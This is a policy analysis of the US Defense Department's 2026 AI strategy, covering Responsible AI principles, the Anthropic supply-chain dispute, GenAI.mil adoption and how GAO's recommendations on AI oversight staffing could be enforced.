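| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies find and test new ways of fighting with AI, and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help commanders, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better and faster simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons within hours |
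| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence relies less on fixed deployments and more on changing pressure |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | All three million military and civilian staff get leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | DOD develops a standard way to build agents for routine tasks |

Each project has one leader and had six months, until 9 July, to give a first demonstration with its intended users. Monthly progress reports go to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Every military department, combatant command and agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. CDAO ranks them all by speed and impact.

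Hegseth also told CDAO to have companies' latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". If the drone team from earlier sections built its software on a commercial model, it could test each new version on 1,000 stored images in an afternoon, but it could not repeat a winter field trial within 30 days, especially if the version came out in July. The team would have to skip the trial, keep the old version, or let analysts use the new one only over terrain where it had already done well.

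CDAO must measure how quickly the seven projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission. DOD will base future funding mainly on use and mission impact. Good measures of mission impact would reward careful teams, since software that mistakes fuel trucks for rocket launchers doesn't help the mission. But usage is far easier to count, and commanders can increase it by ordering people to use the software.

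### The Barrier Removal Board

The memo lists many "blockers" to eliminate, including obstacles in data sharing, contracting, hiring, testing and software approvals. It puts the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the CDAO's superior, in charge of a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a law.

Some barriers are worth removing, and the board would do more for responsible AI than another toolkit if it sped up security approvals. The Marine Corps team that had no Responsible AI tools on its classified network might welcome that. The memo also asks CDAO to help offices accept each other's approvals quickly, which could spare every component from checking the same program again.

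The board could also waive safeguards, since the ethical principles and tenets are not law. DOD would have to notify Congress if the board waived part of Directive 3000.09 for an autonomous weapon, but probably not if it waived a component's rule that target recognition software must pass a test in snow before an unarmed drone can use it. It is unclear what the board has waived so far.

Hegseth had already cut the staff of the operational test office in 2025. In his speech at SpaceX in Texas on 12 January, he said DOD would now treat barriers in testing and several other areas as "operational risks", according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He told anyone who wanted to block progress that they could "work somewhere else". That remark may make testers reluctant to report a serious fault close to a deadline.

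Hegseth also abolished three innovation councils that day, complaining about bodies that meet and write memos "but never decide". He left the Responsible AI Working Council in place.

### A new meaning for Responsible AI

One short part of the memo, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", deals with Responsible AI. It contains three orders:

- CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, as another primary criterion for buying them.
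- The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which DOD buys AI services.
- CDAO must make sure that all of DOD's existing AI policy guidance agrees with the memo. This order has no deadline.

Hegseth justified the benchmarks by saying that ideological "tuning" stops models from giving truthful answers. The memo does not say how to measure objectivity. CDAO could ask a chatbot several hundred factual questions, including some on politically sensitive subjects, and check the answers. That test would be of little use for the drone software, which does not generate opinions, and a buyer would learn much more from the software's error rate.

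The contract language concerns usage policies, in which AI companies list what customers may not do with their models. GAO describes this part of the strategy as a clarification of Responsible AI, which understates a large change. Responsible AI mainly concerned how DOD should build and use AI under the 2020 principles, and the memo extends it to what companies may forbid DOD to do.

Hegseth went further in the speech, saying that "effective immediately" responsible AI meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws". Truthfulness overlaps with the reliable principle, but his definition includes nothing about keeping records that an auditor can check or being able to switch a system off. He also said that "gone are the days of equitable AI", which is hard to reconcile with the equitable principle.

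Defense One is right that the memo never mentions the ethical use of AI. It also argues that under the "any lawful use" clause, AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general, rather than a higher standard of "meaningful human control". This is less convincing, because DOD's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a different and looser standard, and a clause in a supplier's contract does not repeal it. DOD can insist that a company allow every lawful use and still forbid its own troops from some of those uses. Defense One acknowledges that the strategy did not rescind the existing policy on human control, but reasonably worries that commanders will interpret the two differently.

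### Whether the principles and tenets still apply

The principles and tenets almost certainly remain in force. The memo neither names nor cancels them. It cites a memo called "Creating Data Advantage," which concerns data catalogues and dates from May 2021, the same month Hicks issued the tenets. GAO described both the principles and the tenets as current guidance in October 2026, and Czyz also treated the tenets as current in her comments to NPR. The latest published version of Directive 3000.09 also quotes the principles.

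Hegseth's spoken definition does not change this by itself, because the signed memo does not contain it and DOD normally changes policy in writing. But he told the whole department in the speech what he wanted, and a project manager might reasonably conclude that nobody would get in trouble for ignoring the tenets.

The order to align existing guidance with the memo is a bigger threat to the guidelines, because CDAO could use it to rewrite them piece by piece. The equitable principle is most at risk, but CDAO could still keep most of its practical value by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy. If the drone software mistakes farm vehicles for launchers more often in one region than in another, it is making factual errors, and Hegseth's standard requires models that are "factually accurate". The other four principles conflict only with the memo's deadlines, since keeping records, testing and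 monitoring take time.

DOD could settle the question with one sentence confirming or cancelling each document. Until it does, teams have to weigh older guidelines that it has not withdrawn against a newer memo from an official who outranks the one who signed the tenets.

### The dispute with Anthropic

DOD was demanding unrestricted lawful use before the January memo made it a rule for every supplier. In the autumn of 2025, the department was discussing a new deployment of Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, on GenAI.mil. DOD told the company to remove all its usage restrictions, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

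Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. On 24 February 2026, he gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth had the company designated a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

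Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but said DOD was free to choose another supplier. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government planned to appeal. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority found that DOD "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised.

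That decision lets DOD keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

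The two restrictions would have been a weak safeguard because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how DOD used the model. The reasons behind the restrictions matter more for Responsible AI. DOD's "reliable" principle requires it to test a system for each defined use, and testers need to know if the developer has warned that its model is unreliable for one of those uses. DOD could reject a company's veto and still treat its warning as technical evidence. But after this dispute, some companies may be slower to put such warnings in writing.

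### How quickly adoption has grown

GenAI.mil is the easiest of the seven projects to measure. DOD launched the website in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and by 9 January it had more than 800,000 unique users, according to an official cited in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Over 1.3 million people had used it by the beginning of May, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* reported a total of almost 1.7 million by early July.

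In September, the site had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). This figure is more impressive than the earlier ones, which included people who had tried the site once and never returned. Two million is about two-thirds of DOD's three million staff, but the share of staff who used the site is lower because contractors also use it. About half a million people were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*), although it is unclear how much use qualifies someone as one.

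New models have arrived more slowly. In his January speech, Hegseth said that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would go live on GenAI.mil later that month. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that DOD announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. ChatGPT had first gone through months of security testing, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. This suggests that the department's security checks survived the order to remove blockers, at least for a chatbot in unclassified work. The delay does not prove that DOD is missing its 30-day target, because adding a new supplier takes longer than installing an update from an existing one.

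DOD is also bringing commercial AI into more sensitive work. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for a more sensitive level. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details.

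The Marine Corps had reported the previous summer that it lacked Responsible AI tools on networks of this kind. If that is still true, teams there will get some of the most capable models before they get the software to check them. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent on 2 July, questioned the agreements. It also raised the possible misuse of the tools and how DOD informs Congress and the public about their use.

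Hegseth also extended the push to weapons in September, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command that will focus on autonomous weapons, including drones, NPR reported.

### Hegseth's argument

Hegseth's case for speed in the memo and the speech has five steps:

1. Military AI is a race, and will be for the foreseeable future.
2. The side that innovates and updates its technology fastest will win.
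3. DOD is slow because its staff and committees take months or years to reach decisions.
4. Rapid experiments are worth their failures, because failure speeds up learning.
5. Therefore "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Few people in this debate dispute that rivals are working hard on military AI, and GAO makes the same point. There is also plenty of evidence that DOD is slow. For example, CDAO waited years for its own charter. But Responsible AI probably didn't cause the delays, since a three-person division and a council that had stopped meeting can't have held up many of the department's 378 use cases. Contracting, security approvals and missing data are more plausible causes, and the memo addresses all of them.

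The step about failure is the weakest part of the argument. SpaceX can learn quickly from a rocket that explodes because everyone sees it and the company can build another. Target recognition software may miss a launcher without anyone noticing, or wrongly lead a crew to fire on a fuel truck, causing deaths that no later update can undo. Failing fast is a good way to develop GenAI.mil, where users can check most answers and a bad summary wastes a few minutes. But the memo applies the same approach to Agent Network, whose tools are supposed to help with decisions all the way to a strike.

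The conclusion also depends on what "imperfect alignment" means, which the memo does not define. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he is accepting that some systems will misbehave. But in the speech he used the phrase straight after complaining about slow committees, so he may have meant agreement between offices. That claim would be much less alarming and quite sensible, since DOD could field a well-tested system before every office had approved the plan.

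Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, has defended the policy in similar terms. He responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. This is a fair objection to the United States stopping on its own, but it doesn't address a request for two more months of testing for a particular system.

### GAO's argument

GAO makes its case in a few lines and leaves some steps implicit. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

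1. Rivals are investing heavily in AI in ways that threaten security, and DOD is speeding up its own work.
2. AI only helps if troops use it, and they will adopt it quickly if they have confidence in it.
3. Responsible development gives them good reason for confidence.
4. Therefore DOD must develop AI responsibly as it speeds up.

GAO and Hegseth both want troops to have useful AI soon, and they disagree mostly about what stands in the way. Hegseth blames procedures, while GAO worries that troops will not trust the AI they are given.

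GAO's second step rests on the old claim that trust speeds adoption, for which DOD has never offered much evidence. The growth of GenAI.mil counts somewhat against it. Usage more than doubled in 2026 while most posts in the Responsible AI Division were empty, so people evidently did not need a well-staffed oversight office before trying a chatbot. However, they may have trusted it because they had used similar products at home and their leaders were telling them to use it. Neither reason would help a pilot decide whether to trust a box that an AI system draws on a screen.

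The third step is sounder, but good tests give people reason for confidence only if the system passes them. If it fails, responsible development should make troops less willing to use it, and adoption should slow. GAO could have made a stronger argument by saying that some AI should be adopted slowly.

### What evidence would decide between them

A made-up example shows the disagreement. Suppose the analysts watching the drone's video find 50 rocket launchers a month without software. Sound software would raise this to 70, but faulty software would lower it to 40 because the analysts would trust the software and stop searching the rest of the picture. Testing would take two months and would find and fix any fault.

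If the unit tests first, it gains 20 launchers a month for the last ten months of the year, or 200 in total. If it fields the software immediately and the software works, it gains 240. If the software is faulty, the unit finds 30 fewer launchers a month than it would with working software, until someone notices and fixes the problem. If *p* is the probability of a fault and *m* is the number of months before it is noticed and fixed, the expected gain from fielding immediately is 240 − 30*pm*.

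If analysts would notice a fault within two months, fielding immediately is better unless the chance of a fault is above two-thirds. If they would take eight months, testing first is better once the chance is above one in six. The example counts only missed launchers. Including the harm from firing on the wrong vehicle would strengthen the case for testing, and a war expected next month would strengthen the case for speed.

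So the answer depends heavily on how often new systems have serious faults and how long those faults go unnoticed, and it differs from one system to another. Hegseth's approach needs good monitoring even more than GAO's does, because a team that skips a test relies on finding the fault in the field. The memo calls for feedback from operators "within days not years", but three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

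DOD could collect most of the evidence from its own projects:

- **The cause of delays.** For each system, DOD could record how many days went on testing, how many on paperwork and how many on waiting for somebody to reply. If testing accounts for a small share, cutting it will not gain much time.
- **Faults found before and after fielding.** If tests rarely find anything serious, Hegseth's case becomes stronger. If troops keep finding faults that a two-week test would have caught, GAO's does.
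- **Use without orders.** A comparison of well-tested and poorly tested tools would be a fairer test of GAO's claim about confidence if it covered only units where using them is voluntary.
- **The cost of waiting.** Exercises could pit a unit with last year's software against one with this year's, to show how much a delay costs in combat.

CDAO already has to report every month on the speed of the seven projects. If it also included the number of serious faults and how long each went unnoticed, the Deputy Secretary could compare the time a project had saved by moving fast with the faults that resulted.

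## GAO's recommendations, the Pentagon's response and what can enforce them

GAO made two recommendations in October 2026, and neither would slow any of Hegseth's seven projects. It addressed both to the Secretary of Defense, who is supposed to make sure that CDAO carries them out:

- **The Working Council.** CDAO should issue a charter that defines the council's roles, its responsibilities and how often it meets.
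- **The Responsible AI Division.** CDAO should take action on the division's workforce needs, to help DOD meet its own objectives for responsible AI.

The first recommendation concerns the council, which doesn't regulate anything, so NPR is misleading when it describes the recommendation as being about "the office charged with overseeing AI regulation".

GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out some older GAO recommendations about AI. DOD had accepted these, at least in part, between 2022 and 2024, but they were still open in May 2026.

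### An agreement with no date

DOD responded to the report with an email indicating "concurrence with both of our recommendations", according to Bot Mutiny. After GAO's 2023 report on the AI workforce, DOD sent written comments and later a plan with target dates. DOD has no public plan this time, and EconoTimes reported that GAO had set no completion date.

A GAO representative told NPR that DOD had not carried out either recommendation by 22 October, but GAO had published the report only eight days earlier, so the delay means very little. The Pentagon did not respond when NPR asked when it planned to act. The lack of response is slightly more informative, because an office with a draft charter could easily have said it had one. It is unclear whether DOD has since issued a charter or hired anyone for the division.

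Federal law gives the head of an agency 180 days to tell congressional committees in writing what the agency has done about GAO's recommendations. For this report, the deadline is 12 April 2027. Hegseth could meet it by writing that the work is still under way, but the committees could then hold him to that statement.

DOD's agreement on staffing is hard to reconcile with CDAO officials' statement to GAO that they were unlikely to fill the division's vacancies or add staff during the restructuring. The officials may have said this months before DOD sent its email, and managers may since have decided to hire. DOD may also plan to meet the division's needs in other ways, such as borrowing staff or moving duties to CDAO's Policy Branch.

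DOD may have agreed only because it was the easiest reply, since disagreeing would have meant arguing that three people were enough. The person who wrote the email may also have believed that the division needed more staff but had no authority to hire them. A date for filling the first post would be much better evidence of DOD's intentions than the email.

### Four older recommendations

The older recommendations come from two reports. In March 2022, GAO made seven recommendations on DOD's AI strategies, its inventory of AI projects and how its organisations work together on AI. DOD agreed with all seven, and GAO now counts six as implemented. In December 2023, GAO made three more, on the AI workforce. DOD partly agreed with those and has not fully carried out any.

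| Year | What GAO asked for | DOD's reply | Latest details on GAO's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Guidance and agreements that define who does what when DOD's organisations collaborate on AI | Agreed | CDAO's own charter came out in November 2024, but DOD had not published a second directive, on components' roles, by August 2025 |
| 2023 | Make specific organisations responsible for the remaining steps to define and identify the AI workforce | Partly agreed, then agreed in August 2024 | DOD planned to finish by the end of March 2027 |
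| 2023 | A timeline for those steps | Partly agreed | DOD planned to label AI jobs in its personnel data by September 2026 but said it needed more money |
| 2023 | A personnel plan that matches DOD's other plans on AI | Partly agreed | Partially addressed: the plan now includes trials of new ways to hire AI specialists, but DOD's plans still use different terms |

By September 2025, DOD had given GAO no new information on the three workforce recommendations. The target date for labelling AI jobs has now passed, and it is unclear whether DOD met it.

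Labels on personnel records would help with the division's vacancies. If CDAO wanted to borrow an engineer who had tested target recognition software, it could use the labels to search the whole department. Without them, it has to ask around and may never hear about a good candidate in a small agency.

The 2022 recommendation is the closest precedent for the council's charter, since it was also for DOD to write down who is responsible for what. In September 2024, officials expected CDAO's charter within a month and the directive on components' roles after that. The charter came out in November, and DOD ordered an update nine months later when it moved CDAO.

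DOD reorganises its AI offices so often that CDAO could always find a reason to wait before defining anyone's role. It would do better to issue the council's charter now and amend it after the restructuring. The charter could be two pages, and most of its contents, such as a requirement to meet every three months, would not depend on who CDAO's head reports to.

### What GAO can do when an agency delays

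GAO cannot make DOD follow a recommendation. It can only monitor what DOD does and report to Congress and the public. Its website lists each recommendation as open or closed, sometimes with a note that the agency has partially addressed it, and GAO updates the entry when it has confirmed new information. This puts mild pressure on DOD, because anyone can read there that it agreed in 2022 to define its organisations' roles and had still not done so more than three years later.

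GAO also sends agencies a yearly letter about the recommendations it considers most important. The latest one to Hegseth, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), is dated 28 July. According to the letter, DOD had implemented 67% of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government. DOD had 1,567 open recommendations in July, of which GAO considered 53 a priority.

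DOD does not seem to be catching up. In November 2023 the rates were 75% for the government and 69% for DOD, according to MeriTalk, so the gap has grown from six percentage points to ten. (MeriTalk describes its figures as covering recommendations made four years earlier rather than five, so the comparison is imperfect.)

If the 67% rate applied to the new recommendations, DOD would have about a two-in-three chance of implementing each one by late 2031. It has implemented a similar share of the AI recommendations from 2022 and 2023, six out of ten. Most of those six called for a document that a central office could write, while the other four require several organisations to agree on something or change their own records. If that pattern holds, DOD is more likely to complete the council's charter than the average recommendation. It is probably less likely to staff the division, which requires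 money, candidates and managers willing to hire.

Five years is also a long time in AI. GenAI.mil reached two million weekly users about nine months after its launch. If DOD filled the division's posts in 2031, GAO would count that as a success in its statistics, but teams would have made most of their decisions about the systems now in development long before the new staff arrived.

GAO could add the two recommendations to its priority list, which would bring them to the Secretary's personal attention. GAO's July letter, which predates the recommendations, highlights military readiness, weapons buying and financial management, and none of its examples concerns AI. But priority status has a limited effect. By July 2026, DOD had implemented 17 of the 79 priority recommendations it had in June 2025, and GAO had removed 16 others from the list. A missing charter for a working group would also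 compete for the Secretary's attention with the replacement of the country's nuclear missiles and the Pentagon's failure to get a clean audit.

### What would close the two recommendations

For each of the six closed recommendations from 2022, GAO accepted a document from DOD as evidence, such as a strategy, a roadmap or a memo on common terms.

GAO can accept a different solution from the one it recommended. It had asked DOD to plan how to develop the Joint Common Foundation, the department's shared platform for building AI, and bring users onto it. DOD wrote a roadmap but later stopped supporting the platform. In September 2025, CDAO told GAO that people across the department were using alternatives. GAO counted the recommendation as implemented.

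Another of the six recommendations shows how little may change before GAO closes one. GAO had asked for guidance that included performance indicators for AI. DOD promised such indicators in its 2023 strategy, and guidance issued in 2024 described a process for developing and assessing them. That met GAO's request, so it closed the recommendation. Yet CDAO still had no metrics for responsible AI in 2026, Bureaucracy Times reported. Without them, the Deputy Secretary had no good way to tell whether responsible AI was working.

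A signed charter that covers the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency should be enough to close the recommendation. GAO might not wait to see whether the council meets, so DOD could get credit for the charter and then let the council lapse again. Minutes from a year of meetings would be more convincing evidence that the council is working, especially if they recorded decisions.

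The requirements for closing the staffing recommendation are less clear. GAO wants CDAO to "take action to address Responsible AI workforce needs", but does not specify hiring seven new employees. Filling all ten posts would almost certainly be enough. DOD might also satisfy GAO by studying the division's work, moving some of it elsewhere and showing that someone was doing it, much as it did with the abandoned platform.

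The worst outcome would be for DOD to abolish the seven empty posts, which would cut the division's vacancy rate from 70% to zero without giving project teams any more help. GAO should therefore ask for evidence of the help teams receive. For example, if the drone team asks how many launchers its software may miss in snow, GAO should check whether someone with relevant experience answers and how long that takes. CDAO could keep a simple log of such requests, which its own managers could also use.

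### What Congress can order

GAO calls its suggestion to Congress a "matter for congressional consideration". Congress has no duty to act on one, and often takes years when it does. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress*, published in May 2026, counts more than 1,150 such matters since 2000, of which nearly 80% have closed. That looks better than DOD's record, but it covers 25 years and can include matters that GAO dropped because circumstances had changed. In the year before the May report, Congress fully addressed only 11, and 277 were still open. Members had introduced bills that would at least partly address 103 of those, so the difficulty is often in getting a bill passed.

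The suggestion covers only the older recommendations. A law that followed it exactly would make DOD define its organisations' roles and identify its AI workforce, but Congress would have to add any requirement to charter the council or staff the division.

The annual defence act is the most likely place for such an order. GAO says the fiscal 2026 act contained more than 60 directives to agencies that were consistent with its work. By mid-October, the full House had passed its fiscal 2027 version, H.R. 8800, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed S. 4784 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Both chambers have to pass the same text before it can go to the president.

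The House and Senate committees' AI provisions concern weapons and targeting and would not give the Responsible AI Division any staff. Both committees finished their versions of the act before GAO published its report, and it is unclear whether the final act will address GAO's findings.

Negotiators could still deal with most of GAO's concerns in half a page. For example, the act could require DOD to:

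- issue the council's charter and the directive on components' roles within 90 days
- report twice a year on how many of the division's posts are filled
- publish the status of the Pathway's 64 actions.

Putting the meeting schedule into law would also protect it from Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board. The board could waive a schedule in a charter that CDAO issued on its own authority, but not one that Congress had put into the act.

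Congress could also use its control over funding, and GAO mentions withholding funds as a way to make agencies act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a spending bill of nearly $1.1 trillion. If a specialist costs DOD $200,000 a year, filling the seven posts would cost $1.4 million. That is about one dollar in every 800,000 in the bill, so DOD can clearly afford them. Extra money would achieve little unless managers were also free to hire, and withholding money from CDAO would punish the office that needs the staff. It would make more sense to withhold part of a budget that matters to senior leaders, such as their travel budget.

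### The new majority in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will have more power to hold hearings than to pass laws, because a new law needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. President Trump is unlikely to welcome a law that restricts his administration's AI policy, but a requirement to fill a few posts might pass as part of a large defence bill that he wanted to sign.

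Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, has a separate bill on military AI. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and she would have to reintroduce it. It would then have a better chance of a committee vote but face the same obstacle at the White House. If the outgoing Congress finishes the fiscal 2027 defence act, the first one the new majority can write will be the fiscal 2028 act, which may not pass until late 2027.

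Oversight can start much sooner. In July, Senator Warren could send DOD questions about its AI contracts but could not compel answers. From January, her party's committee chairs will decide which hearings to hold and will be able to seek subpoenas for documents. They may get some Republican support. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon while Republicans controlled both houses.

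Repeating GAO's survey would take months, but a congressional hearing could produce some answers in an afternoon. Members could ask the head of CDAO how many of the ten posts are filled, when the council last met and which of the 64 actions DOD has dropped. GAO staff could testify at the same hearing and say whether the answers matched their records.
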